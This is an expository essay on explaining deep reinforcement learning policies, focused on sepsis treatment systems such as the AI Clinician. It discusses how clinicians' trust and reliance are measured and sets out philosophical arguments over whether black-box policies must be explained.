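# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies to the people who must act on them in medicine, finance and law

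## What a learned policy is and who has to act on it

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make learned decision rules understandable to people. Such a rule, called a policy, gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. To learn a policy, a program tries many sequences of actions, receives a numerical reward for how well each one turned out, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, a set of numerical weights that training gradually adjusts, so it can handle situations too numerous to list.

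Reinforcement learning became well known through board games and video games, and medicine took it up soon after. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied it to intensive care. Most were from the last three years of that period, and 16 concerned drug doses. Finance and law offer similar problems, such as how fast to sell a large holding of shares. In all three fields, somebody with a professional duty acts on the output and somebody else bears the consequences. Both can see what goes into a deep network and what comes out, but neither can follow how it works. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers that address this problem.

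### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical case is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to suggest treatment for adults with sepsis in intensive care (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Sepsis is an infection that has led to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give these patients intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Good doctors differ on how much of each to give and when to start.

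To turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, the team had to define the states a patient could be in. They took the records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each step held 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps from the training records into 750 groups of similar readings, and each group is a state. After that, the computation uses nothing about a patient except the group number. The team chose 750 as a compromise, since fewer groups would have put dissimilar patients together and many more would have left some groups nearly empty.

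Each action sets a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next four hours. The team allowed five levels of each (none, plus four ranges drawn from the doses doctors had given), which makes 25 combinations. The reward came only at the end, plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not, so blood pressure did not affect the reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended this choice in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, arguing that treatments which improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival, and that survival is what matters to patients.

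What remained was to work out which action is best in which state. The team counted how often patients in a given state who received a given pair of doses turned up in each other state four hours later. They threw out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would not recommend something doctors had hardly ever tried. From the counts they computed Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy from then on:

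Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is a possible next state. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from s′ under the policy. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.99 per step, so a reward 17 steps ahead counted for about 84% of an immediate one. Because the only rewards were plus or minus 100, a Q-value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, ignoring the discount, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

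The computation started with a random policy, calculated its values, switched each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing. The result is a table with 750 rows and 25 columns. To use it, one finds the row for the patient's state and picks the action whose column has the highest number.

The AI Clinician is a table computed over clustered states, with no deep network, though it often comes up in discussions of deep reinforcement learning, partly because later researchers built experiments with doctors on it. Anyone with the data can audit the table by picking a cell and tracing its number back to the counted transitions. That doesn't mean a doctor can follow it at the bedside, because each row's label is an average over 48 variables and each cell's number depends on the values of all the states the patient might pass through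 afterwards.

The AI Clinician was also a research project, not a product. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the four-hour step "quite coarse" and wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Other researchers have disputed whether its estimated benefit is real. Testing continued nonetheless. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a first study in which off-duty doctors saw the system's advice and a second planned to run in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units.

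### What changes when a network replaces the table

Clustering throws information away. Two patients in the same group get the same suggestion however much they differ within it, and a small change in one reading can tip a patient into another group with another dose. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, set out to avoid this. They built a table over 1,250 clusters as a baseline and beside it a deep Q-network, which calculates Q-values directly from the patient's readings. (The team was working from a 2016 workshop version of the AI Clinician, which is why the networks were in print before the well-known 2018 article.)

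*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) describes their second version, a network small enough to explain in full. Its input is 48 numbers describing the patient. Each of 128 units multiplies all 48 by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, halving it first if it is negative. A second layer of 128 units does the same with the outputs of the first. The network then splits into two parts. One estimates how good the patient's condition is in general, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the rest. Combining these estimates gives 25 Q-values, one for each action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest. The layer sizes imply roughly 24,000 weights, which is tiny by the standards of current networks.

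The network learned from recorded steps, each containing a patient's readings, the doses given, the reward, and the readings four hours later. For each step, the algorithm computed a target equal to the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next step, then adjusted the weights slightly to bring the network's output closer to that target. Training used 80,000 batches of 32 steps.

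Reading all 24,000 weights would not explain the network's policy. Each cell in the table belongs to one state and one action, so it is clear where to start correcting the cell's data. In the network, every weight is used in the calculation for every patient, so an adjustment that improves the output for one kind of patient changes it for others. No weight stands for "low blood pressure" or "give less fluid". If a doctor asks how many similar patients received this dose and what happened to them, the table's builders can answer from their records. The network has no such counts because its weights combine those patients' data with data from thousands of others.

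This matters most where data are scarce. Raghu and colleagues found that the network's choices for the sickest patients departed from those of the doctors, probably because there were so few such cases to learn from, and they advised against relying on the policy for those patients. Yet the network produces 25 Q-values for such a patient just as it does for a more typical one, and the values don't show how little data supports them. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning, a variant that lowers the Q-values of actions rarely seen in the records. This makes the policy more cautious but no easier to interpret.

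The second network also used a different reward. It still received plus 15 at the end if the patient survived and minus 15 if the patient died, but the designers added small penalties and bonuses along the way for changes in organ failure and in lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissue is short of oxygen. These additions help training because the network gets feedback before the end. However, a Q-value no longer simply reflects the chance of survival. It also includes the rewards for organ failure and lactate, in proportions the designers chose, so anyone who wants to explain a dose by its Q-value has to explain that mixture as well.

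Both of the 2017 papers describe the learned policies as clinically interpretable. The team plotted how often the policy chose each dose and found that, like the doctors, it used vasopressors sparingly. This shows how the policy behaves, but not how the network arrives at any particular dose.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a prediction

Much of the work on explaining AI in medicine concerns predictions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a patient will deteriorate. Sepsis care has systems that make predictions and systems that recommend treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes an early model that forecast how much fluid intensive care patients would need on their second day, with an accuracy of 77.8%. The AI Clinician also produces an amount of fluid, but as a recommendation.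 Nobody can give its accuracy as a percentage, because the records do not show what the right amount would have been.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) start from this contrast between diagnosis and treatment in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study with 24 intensive care clinicians. A diagnostic system can learn from and be checked against a known answer, or at least an expert's label, but for treatment the evidence is often missing or the experts disagree. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), whose team includes several of the AI Clinician's creators, likewise say in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that the management of blood pressure and circulation in sepsis has no gold standard. Each patient receives one course of treatment, and what another would have done stays unknown. A patient's death or survival after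 receiving the suggested dose therefore does not show whether the dose was right. Some doses are so extreme that any doctor would reject them, but the right dose is hard to judge in the large middle range, where a policy might add something.

Researchers get around this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data collected while others were making the decisions. It gives some evidence about the policy as a whole but very little about any one dose. Even the overall estimate is unreliable. Raghu and colleagues point out that once the doctor and the learned policy differ at a single step, the usual weighting gives the rest of that patient's record no weight, so the estimate has to rely on a model of what would have happened.

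Delayed rewards also make a policy harder to explain. A patient in the AI Clinician's data may pass through 18 treatment decisions before the reward arrives, and the reward is the same whether all of them were sensible or only two. The reason for a dose therefore lies largely in the future. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low and the policy suggests little fluid. An explanation that lists the readings with most influence on the choice (low pressure, high lactate) only repeats the facts that seemed to call for more fluid. The doctor also needs to know what should happen over the next day if fluid is held back, and why that should lead to a better outcome. One can reconstruct this expected course from the AI Clinician's table, which includes the transition probabilities. A deep Q-network of the kind Raghu and colleagues trained contains only estimates of the total future reward for each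 action, with no forecast of the patient's next state to show the doctor.

A further problem is that a Q-value, by definition, assumes the policy will be followed from then on. A policy might hold back fluid at noon because it would start a vasopressor at four o'clock. If a doctor accepts the noon suggestion but rejects the later one, the patient gets a treatment that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen, and the Q-value for noon no longer applies. This is a realistic worry, since Sivaraman and colleagues watched clinicians accept parts of a recommendation and reject or postpone others. A prediction of the risk of death, by contrast, can be useful even if the doctor ignores later predictions. A complete explanation of a single dose would have to state which later doses it assumes.

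### Who asks, and for what

Nagendran and colleagues write that clinicians, AI researchers and regulators all demand explanations. These groups want to know different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from assuming that an explanation suited to one group will satisfy the others.

Developers want to know whether the policy learned what they meant to teach it, and where it fails. They have time and data, and they can change the reward and train the policy again. They need explanations like the chart of doses by severity of illness that led Raghu and colleagues to distrust their network for the sickest patients.

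The end user, who acts on a policy's output at work, has a much narrower question, such as whether to give this dose to this patient now. An intensive care doctor usually knows things that are not among the 48 variables, for instance that a blood sample was spoiled or that the patient has just come back from surgery. An explanation helps if it lets the doctor see whether the suggestion relies on something they know to be false or out of date. A trader with an order to sell or a loan officer with an application to decide is in much the same position, and all of them have little time to study an explanation. Whether explanations lead such people to trust a policy or follow its advice at the right moments is an empirical question, separate from whether they ask for explanations.

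Affected persons are the people the policy helps make decisions about. None of them chose the system, few could make use of a Q-value, and they usually ask for an explanation afterwards. A patient in septic shock cannot question a dose at the time, so it is often the family who later ask why it was given and whether something else would have made a difference. A borrower wants to know what would have to change for the loan to be approved, and a defendant wants grounds to contest the decision.

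A supervisor or a court asks whether a decision can be justified and who answers for it, whether the review covers one case that went badly or thousands of cases together. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability and safety, uses the AI Clinician as its example. The example fits because the doctor signs the prescription, while the reward, the clusters and the choice of training data came from people who never met the patient. A court would need to know what the system recommended at the time, on what inputs, and what the doctor had been told about its limits. An explanation that reassured the doctor at the bedside might be useless to the court if it did not describe how the policy reached the dose.

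### Kinds of explanation

There are two broad ways to meet these demands. One is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the policy has been trained. Nagendran and colleagues, for example, showed doctors a suggested dose from the AI Clinician together with a ranking of the patient variables that had mattered most. The other is a readable policy, which is simple enough for a person to follow step by step, so it serves as its own explanation. An invented example is a short decision tree: if blood pressure is below a certain level and lactate is above another, start a low dose of vasopressor, and otherwise give none.

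The distinction between a readable policy and a post hoc explanation is not always clear. Saulières lists 10 works that learn a decision tree as the policy from the start and 17 that train a tree to imitate an opaque policy. If the imitating tree replaces the opaque policy, the hospital has a readable policy. If the opaque policy continues to choose the doses, the tree is a post hoc explanation and can misdescribe how those doses are chosen.

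Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one choice in one situation, such as why the policy suggests no fluid for this patient at four o'clock. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as the finding that the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, on average, than doctors gave. Neither kind can easily be derived from the other. The 2018 article ranked the variables that best predicted whether the AI Clinician would recommend each drug. When critics objected, Komorowski and colleagues defended the ranking as a guide to the overall policy but agreed that it did not make the recommendations for an individual patient interpretable.

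## Trust, acceptance, reliance and calibration

A ranking of the variables behind a dose might make a doctor feel better about the AI Clinician, more willing to have it on the ward, or more likely to prescribe what it suggests. Researchers have sometimes called all these effects trust, although an explanation can produce one without the others. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) is a good place to start separating them. It reviews research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems.

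Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as a pilot leaving the autopilot on or a doctor prescribing the suggested dose. They link the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A doctor who believes from experience that a tool works well may come to trust it and intend to use it for the next patient, but then prescribe something else because the tool is slow to load and the nurse is waiting.

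Other writers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of risk that follows from relying on someone. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence. The same confusion can affect tests of explanations. If more doctors follow the advice after reading an explanation, they may trust the advice more, but reading the explanation may also have left them less time to work out a dose themselves.

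A system's trustworthiness is how well it does what its user needs. Lee and See call automation "trustable" if it helps its users judge how far to trust it. These two qualities can conflict, because the algorithm that performs best may be extremely hard to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes do better overall, given how people use it. This is one argument for choosing a readable policy over a deep network.

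Acceptance is the willingness to adopt a system and keep using it. A hospital or doctor decides once whether to adopt the system and may occasionally reconsider, whereas the doctor decides for each patient whether to rely on it.

### Where they come apart

Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a hospital might require its doctors to enter the policy's dose unless they justify a different one in writing. One doctor thinks the policy is unsound, but she follows it because her ward is full and she has no time to write justifications. She relies on the policy almost completely, even though it was the hospital that accepted it and not her.

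Her colleague thinks highly of the tool, recommends it to new staff and opens it on every round, but always prescribes the dose he already had in mind. He may be more confident in himself than in the tool. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, even though the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and equal to theirs.

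He would count as a success and she as a failure in a study based on questionnaires, and the reverse would be true in a study based on prescriptions. Neither study would show whether the patients got the right dose.

### Calibration

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Their examples of too much trust include the pilots of an Airbus A320, who failed to take over as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Their examples of too little trust include operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Later researchers apply the same idea to reliance, calling it overreliance when people follow wrong advice and underreliance when they reject right advice.

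A person can trust a system about the right amount overall but too much in some cases and too little in others. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far that trust is tied to a particular function or situation rather than the whole system. Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on their sepsis network for the sickest patients. A doctor who had the same moderate trust in such a network for every patient could be well calibrated on average while trusting it too much for the sickest patients and too little for the others.

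### Questionnaires and changes of mind

Researchers can measure attitudes by asking people about them. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) had people rate image-recognition systems for trustworthiness, reliability and competence on a six-point scale. They also used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a standard questionnaire with items such as "This explanation of how the machine learner works is satisfying". To measure acceptance, researchers can ask people whether they would use the system. On a hospital ward, they can also count how often doctors open it, though the count is a poor measure of acceptance if the doctors have no choice.

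Measuring reliance requires observing what people do. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines two measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their decision to match the AI's. The switch fraction is better evidence of influence, because a doctor who would have reached the same answer anyway raises the agreement fraction without relying on the AI.

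A dose is a matter of degree, so researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor first plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150, the weight is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the initial dose equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a doctor who goes from 290 to 320 after advice of 300 has a weight of 3.

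Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used this measure with 38 doctors who prescribed for simulated sepsis patients before and after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made some of it unsafe. Doctors changed fluid doses by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice, but they changed vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice. These raw changes were hard to interpret, partly because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors normally give. The measure adjusts for that distance, and it showed no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice.

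The same doctors also rated their agreement with the recommendation on a five-point scale and said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Festor and colleagues included both questions because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

None of these measures includes the dose the patient needed. A weight of 0.25 is ideal if the right dose was 150 but poor if it was 300. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, points out that numerical advice can help even when it is wrong. If the right dose is 200, a doctor who follows mistaken advice to go from 100 to 250 halves her error.

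### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether to start a vasopressor now, the right answer to each is known and the AI is right in 80. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
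| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed | 76 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 78 |

Agreement is a misleading measure of success here, because the explanations raised reliance from 76 cases to 90 but made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, people followed 85% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. With explanations, they followed 92.5% and 80%, a gap of 12.5 points, and made two fewer right decisions than if they had followed the AI every time.

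Matching the overall rate of reliance to the AI's accuracy doesn't solve this. Suppose someone has heard that the AI is right 80% of the time and follows 80% of its recommendations, chosen at random. Out of 100 recommendations, they will on average follow 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Counting the 4 wrong ones they reject, they make 68 right decisions, which is worse than either column of the table even though the rates match. Researchers therefore need separate reliance rates for right and wrong advice.

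Whether the extra reliance does harm also depends on how good the AI is. If it were right in 95 cases and people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the number of right decisions from about 84 to about 89. When the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, the gain from following more good advice outweighs the loss from following more bad advice, even though people are worse at telling the two apart. This assumes that rejecting good advice and following bad advice are equally serious mistakes, which is often untrue in medicine. An increase in trust can therefore be useful when people have been rejecting a good system, as in the paper mills, but nobody can tell from the increase alone whether it is useful.

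Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also collected evidence that trust responds to things unrelated to performance. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. An explanation is also part of what the user sees, so it could raise trust in the same way whatever its content.

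An overall gain in appropriate reliance can look less impressive once results are separated by whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

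Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, went a step further and took people's initial answers into account. They proposed two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person stood firm.

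In the invented example, suppose people working alone would have got right 60 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong, and that they never abandon an answer the AI confirms. Explanations then raise relative AI reliance from 8 in 20 to 14 in 20, and cut relative self-reliance from 12 in 14 to 4 in 14. Measuring the two separately shows that the damage occurred in cases people had already got right.

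A similar trade-off appears in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). People who saw explanations with example cases switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the recommendation. But they were also less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the second difference could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

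### When nobody knows the right answer

Every measure in the table requires knowing which recommendations were right. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly used these measures on tasks with a fixed correct answer, where people could only accept or reject the advice. A sepsis dose has no fixed correct answer, and clinicians can also adjust the recommended dose. Without known right answers, nobody can calculate separate rates for right and wrong advice, or tell whether a sepsis policy is above or below the break-even point of 84%.

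Festor and colleagues dealt with this by designing unsafe advice that most doctors would consider inappropriate, namely extreme under- or overdosing. A panel of intensive care specialists checked the scenarios. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure is a fair measure of whether doctors catch gross errors. "Safe" here only means not extreme, so doctors who stopped a safe dose may have had a better one in mind, and the second figure does not necessarily show underreliance.

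Researchers could extend this approach to ordinary doses by asking experts to label every recommendation, but hospitals want a learned policy partly because it might improve on what experts do now. If a panel marks every departure from normal practice as wrong, doctors will look well calibrated even when they reject advice that could have improved care. A panel that marks departures as right when it is unsure will make doctors look well calibrated when they accept harmful ones. Festor and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it to the doctors' critical judgement, which is reasonable at the bedside but doesn't give researchers a standard for measuring that judgement.

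Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) observes that researchers have not defined appropriate reliance well, though one common definition is agreeing with the AI exactly when it is right. An alternative is to judge how people decide rather than the result. By this standard, a doctor who overrides the policy's recommended dose because she knows the blood sample was spoiled has relied on the policy sensibly, even if the dose would have turned out well. The standard can be applied without knowing the right decision for the patient, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reason.

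Newen and colleagues tested whether people trust a better system more than a worse one. They chose this weaker test because they considered it practically impossible to verify that a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness. That is difficult even in image recognition, where right answers exist, because a trust rating of five out of six doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. In one scenario, participants compared a system that scored 99% on one set of images and 80% on another with a system that scored 95% and 90%. The second deserved more trust because the first had probably memorised part of its data. To run the same test on two sepsis policies, researchers would first have to know which was better, and they could judge that only by off-policy evaluation.

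Most of the measures above also treat each decision as separate, although a policy's recommendations depend on one another. If a doctor follows three of four recommended doses, the agreement fraction is 75%, but this does not show whether the one departure undid the plan behind the other three. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

### Objective measures and what self-reports add

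Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in this field routinely test explanations without involving people. Those who do involve people tend to ask for opinions, such as whether an explanation was clear or which of two they preferred, and the answers can vary with the wording and with who is asked. Gyevnar and Towers also object that researchers often call an explanation successful based on these ratings, without testing whether it serves its purpose for its intended audience.

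They propose measuring what they call actionability, the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. They illustrate it with a small grid world in which a policy controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. Participants study explanations of the soldier's behaviour and then have to use what they learned:

- They predict the soldier's next move. This is easy to score, but people may guess correctly, and single moves say little about a task with thousands of them.
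- They pick the soldier's overall goal from a list, such as protecting the farmers or only killing skeletons. To set this up, researchers train several policies on different rewards.
- They name the soldier's next intermediate goal, such as crossing a bridge. This suits long tasks better, but nobody has an agreed way to establish what the true intermediate goal is.
- They say what change in the situation would lead the soldier to act differently. The test is unsuitable for explanations that already contain the answer.

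Gyevnar and Towers suggest scoring a team of people and a policy on how well it completes the task and how often its members get in each other's way. They recommend always including a group that sees no explanation, because a team may do well without one. They also suggest recording how long people take, although they call that measure very noisy.

These tests improve on asking people whether an explanation was helpful. The goal test would carry over well to sepsis, where researchers could train one policy on survival alone and another partly on lactate, then see whether an explanation lets doctors tell them apart. But most of the tests measure whether people can predict what a policy will do, and a doctor can correctly predict that a policy will hold back fluid without knowing whether it should. Actionability as defined also covers any change in behaviour, including the 14 extra recommendations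 people followed in the invented example. The team score comes closest to measuring what matters to an end user, but in sepsis it would be survival, which takes a large trial to measure.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep questionnaires. They suggest comparing the answers with behaviour, for instance to see whether people who feel confident also perform better, and using the answers to study whether people are likely to adopt a system. Researchers need both a test and a self-report to find people who are confidently wrong about a policy, who may be worse off than people who never saw an explanation.

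Self-reports partly reflect behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That leaves more than four fifths of the variation in their behaviour unexplained. In some experiments with learned policies, ratings and performance diverged altogether.

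Self-reports are most useful where behaviour is ambiguous. If a hospital requires doctors to justify in writing any departure from the policy, a doctor who follows it because she has no time to write a justification will prescribe the same treatments as one who follows it because he believes its recommendations are right. If the hospital drops the requirement, the first doctor will probably stop using the policy and the second will not. Asking them is the simplest way to tell them apart in advance.

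## The argument that black-box policies must be explained

People who call for explanations of learned policies usually give several reasons at once. They say that doctors should not follow advice blindly and that hospitals will not adopt a system their staff distrust, and often add that patients deserve to know why they received a treatment. These reasons support different conclusions, so a good objection to one may leave the others standing. Laid out separately, they make an argument with five premises:

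1. A person should follow high-stakes advice only with good grounds for thinking it right in the case at hand.
2. The output of a black-box policy gives its user no such grounds.
3. An explanation supplies them.
4. Without an explanation, users will not accept the system.
5. Institutions owe reasons to the people their decisions affect.

Premises 1 to 3 concern warranted trust, meaning trust that rests on good grounds. If every doctor in a hospital happily followed an unexplained policy, someone who holds these premises would say the doctors were taking an unjustified risk. Premise 4 is a prediction about how people will behave, so only evidence about adoption can settle it, and those doctors would be a counterexample. Premise 5 is about an obligation, which holds even if explanations never change anybody's trust. For example, a hospital owes a family its reasons for giving a certain dose,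 even if hearing them makes the family trust the hospital less.

Premises 1 to 3 do not establish that black-box policies must be explained, because something other than an explanation might also supply good grounds. A doctor who knows that patients did better in a large trial when their doctors followed the policy has grounds for following it, even if she has no idea how it works. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that only an explanation can supply good grounds. Much of the philosophical opposition targets that assumption.

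### Grounds that do not depend on understanding

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the strong form of the demand for explanation, using a definition from William Swartout, an early researcher on systems that explain themselves. Under this definition, a system justifies its advice by showing that the advice is reasonable given the principles of the field. Either the system or the expert relying on it has to connect the recommendation to known causes and effects. For a sepsis dose, that would mean explaining what fluid does to this patient's circulation, and a ranking of the variables that mattered most would fall well short.

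London objects that medicine often fails this test even when no computers are involved. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades while its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence of the results gave them good grounds for both. He argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to produce a result and check it can matter more than being able to explain it. He adds that the most powerful techniques often gain their accuracy by giving up access to "the knowledge within the machine". If hospitals insist on explanations and get less accurate systems, some patients will be worse off.

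The comparison with aspirin is only partly persuasive. Researchers could test whether aspirin relieves pain without knowing its mechanism, because they were testing one claim about one substance that is the same in every hospital. A sepsis policy makes a different recommendation in each of a vast number of situations. It can "work", in that patients do better on average when doctors follow it, and still give bad advice for some of them. London is also writing mainly about diagnosis and prediction, where researchers can check each output against a known answer, which they cannot do for a dose.

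Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, develop the same line of thought into a general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. A doctor can therefore be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if there is good evidence that it is reliable. They say this evidence can come from checks that the program does what its designers intended and fits the facts, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions change, its history of success and failure, and the judgement of experts. If they are right, premise 2 is true only of the output taken by itself, because a doctor can have grounds for trusting a recommended dose when the system's record is known.

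Durán and Jongsma think that even when a result is reliable, a doctor still has to deliberate about whether acting on it is desirable for this patient. This matters more for a treatment policy than for a diagnostic tool, because a diagnosis leaves the choice of treatment open, whereas a recommended dose already contains a judgement about what counts as a good outcome. The AI Clinician was rewarded only for survival at 90 days. A policy could achieve that extremely reliably and still give the wrong advice for a patient who would rather have a comfortable week than a month on a ventilator. To deliberate as Durán and Jongsma require, the doctor has to know what the policy was trained to maximise, and a record of success is not enough unless it includes what counted as success. The developers can provide this modest explanation in a sentence.

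John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) make a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. A consultant explaining why she chose a dose describes what she believed about the patient and what she hoped to achieve, not what her neurons did. Patients and colleagues accept such explanations, even though research in psychology suggests that people's accounts of their own decisions are often wrong. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that regulators should require only the same kind of explanation from algorithms, stated in terms of aims and information rather than internal mechanisms.

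This lowers the standard for an explanation without removing it, and a deep policy may not meet even the lower standard. "The policy is holding back fluid because it expects to start a vasopressor soon" is the right sort of explanation, but a deep Q-network contains no forecast of the patient's next state, so the sentence may correspond to nothing inside it. There are also reasons other than prejudice against machines to treat a consultant differently from a policy. She shares her colleagues' training, so they have a fair idea of the mistakes she is likely to make. If someone tells her that the blood sample was spoiled, she can reconsider, while a policy that takes 48 numbers has no input for that information. She can also lose her licence. Her colleagues therefore have grounds for relying on her that do not come from her explanation, and a new policy starts without any of them.

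### The missing track record

The most effective reply to these critics is to accept their principle that reliability can replace understanding, but question whether learned policies satisfy it. The principle applies only when someone has established that a policy is reliable. The evidence for sepsis policies is much weaker than the evidence for aspirin because it comes mostly from off-policy evaluation.

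Getting better evidence is expensive. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether doctors who see a policy's advice lose 23% of their patients instead of 25%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. Putting in 0.25 and 0.23 gives about 7,100 patients per group, or more than 14,000 in all. That is not far short of the 17,083 admissions in the records behind the AI Clinician. If the developers then retrain the policy on newer data, they have a different policy, and it is unclear how much of the result carries over. Aspirin does not have this problem.

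A trial result is also an average, while premise 1 requires grounds in the case at hand. Suppose a trial shows that following the policy helps patients overall, but the policy harms the sickest tenth, for whom there was little training data. A doctor who knows only the overall result seems to have good grounds for following the policy with one of those patients, even though doing so is a bad decision. An explanation of the policy might warn her. Breaking down the trial results by severity of illness might also warn her without one, though an estimate based on a tenth of the patients would be much less precise.

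The missing track record weakens the case against explanation less than it first seems to, and it also does little to support the case for explanation. Giving a doctor a fluent explanation of an untested policy does not test the policy, so the lack of evidence directly supports more testing. Before testing begins, explanations can help people decide whether a policy is sensible enough to try on patients.

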